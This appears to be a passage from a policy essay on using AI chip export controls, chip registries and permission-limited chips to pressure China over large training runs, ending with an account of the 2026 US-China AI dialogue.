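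Belfield would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number, then add records of who holds each chip and random audits. Security features on the chips would come later. The industry's concentration makes this plan more practical. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate their nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59.

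The governments that control those steps would have to keep two promises. The first is to refuse chips to any country without a certificate. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would all have to apply the same test, and if any of them sold chips or chipmaking tools outside the agreement, countries would have less reason to join. The second is to supply every country that qualifies, including China. The United States could break that promise on its own by using the foreign direct product rule to stop a sale that Taiwan or South Korea had approved. The agreement would also conflict with the aim of keeping the largest possible lead over China, because a certified China could buy the best chips and catch up.

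American policy does not treat chips as a reward for restraint. President Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, so China would get them just by waiting. China's reluctance to buy the H200 also suggests that older chips would be a weak reward. Current chips would be more attractive, but their appeal would fade as Chinese chips improved. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build, so the reward may lose much of its value before anyone can offer it.

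The proposal also depends on AI progress continuing to need huge amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced that need. A country that had imported its chips could also leave the agreement and keep using them. The same problem is the main difficulty in threatening a training run.

### A demand to halt a training run

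Suppose a coalition learns of a very large training run in China and tells Beijing to stop it. If Beijing refuses, the United States will end chip sales and its allies will stop servicing chipmaking tools. Belfield writes that the most capable systems take months to train, so assume this run has four months left when Beijing refuses and the cut-off begins.

These figures are invented. China has 100 units of installed computing power, and the run uses 40 of them. China normally adds five units a month, two from chips it buys abroad and three from its own factories. Without servicing, the factories lose a quarter of their remaining capacity each year, as in the earlier example. China has no stockpiles, and installed chips do not wear out.

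| Time after the cut-off begins | No cut-off | Chip sales stop, servicing continues | Chip sales and servicing both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 120 | 112 | 111 |
| 1 year | 160 | 136 | 131 |
| 3 years | 280 | 208 | 171 |

The run finishes on time in every column. Even under the full cut-off, China has more computing power after four months than it started with, and the 40 units that the run is using are unaffected. Stockpiled chips, memory and spare parts would make the early effect even smaller. By the third year, however, China has 39% less computing power than it would have had.

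The threat can therefore stop the run only if Beijing cares enough about the later loss of chips. It may not if it expects the finished model to be worth more than those chips, or if it expects the allies to resume sales long before three years have passed, since they would be giving up years of trade to punish a four-month run.

A demand that China stop a training run would also expire when the run ended, because China could no longer comply. The coalition would then have to decide what to do with the cut-off. Keeping it would be denial rather than coercion, while lifting it would leave China with both the model and its restored supplies. The coalition could instead ask China to delete the model, but a copy is easy to hide. Assurance is a severe problem here because Beijing would have to believe in advance that the coalition would lift a cut-off it had good reasons to keep.

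A threat about future training runs better suits a harm that builds up slowly. The coalition could promise to supply and service China's chip factories as long as no Chinese run exceeds a certain size. The demand would last as long as the harm takes to build up, so China could comply at any point and save what remains of its future capacity. The coalition would also have many chances to check compliance and adjust its response. Because this is deterrence, Beijing could comply without visibly backing down. However, a cap is harder to verify than a halt at a known site, and the coalition would have to keep selling China what it threatens to withhold.

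Rented computing is the main exception, because the owner of the data centre could end access in the middle of the run. According to Gulf News, the new American restrictions had slowed the development of some Chinese models by 4 December 2026. This evidence is thin, because it comes barely two weeks after the rule took effect and lacks details of which models were slowed or by how much. It fits the expectation that losing rented computing hurts sooner than losing tools. But the rule gives Chinese developers a reason to train their next models at home, where the same threat would not work.

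Chips that need regular permission to run would remove much of the difference between rented and installed computing. Ansari describes a design in which each chip has an allowance that falls as it works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless someone with the right key renews it. A coalition that held the keys could halt a run without sending an inspector. But no working version exists, and a government that feared such coercion would avoid buying the chips.

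### Where allied dissent would matter

In the example, if the allies refuse to stop servicing tools, China gains one extra unit of computing power after four months and 37 after three years. A disagreement between the US and Dutch governments would therefore make almost no difference to a threat against the current run. That threat would be weak even if every ally supported it, because public unity might raise p, but H would still be too small in the time that matters.

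Dissent matters much more for a cap on future runs. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to be ready to stop servicing for years. The allies would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. The Dutch government could refuse to act without breaking its word if American intelligence reported an oversized run and it doubted the evidence. Inspectors whom all the allies trusted would reduce that risk.

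Dutch or Japanese dissent would hardly matter for rented computing. American rules already apply to the chips in foreign data centres, so Washington would mainly need the host governments' help to find out who is really using them.

A Secure Chips Agreement would need the most agreement among allies, because an ally could damage it either by selling to a country that had not qualified or by refusing to sell to one that had. Sabotage needs the least, because an ally that opposed it could withhold intelligence or complain afterwards but could not protect the target by resuming sales.

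### The AI talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks directly. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks. China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls them the AI dialogue.

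*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes statements in which the US and China each described the purpose of their talks as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither description mentions chips. The two governments planned more talks for November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said beforehand that he expected them to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control.

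Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, HeadTopics reports, although new American limits on rented computing took effect the same day. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

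Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. So far, the two governments have agreed on the kind of limit that is easiest to promise and that outsiders can hardly check.

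Chip controls are not formally on the dialogue's agenda, but they are closely related to it. Bessent leads the American side both on AI and in the trade talks with China, which produced the truce that suspended the affiliates rule. He could in principle offer chips in return for a limit on training runs. However, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported him saying that he expects no change in policy on Nvidia's exports and that the restrictions will stay. Beijing called the curbs on rented computing "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, but the curbs came with no demand, so they are denial in the sense used here.

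Keeping chips out of the AI dialogue lets the two governments discuss accidents and model testing without first settling their trade disputes. It also means that nobody is offering China anything in return for limiting its AI programme. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Agreeing on methods for testing models or reporting incidents would be a smaller step, but it would give both governments some practice in checking each other's claims about their AI systems.
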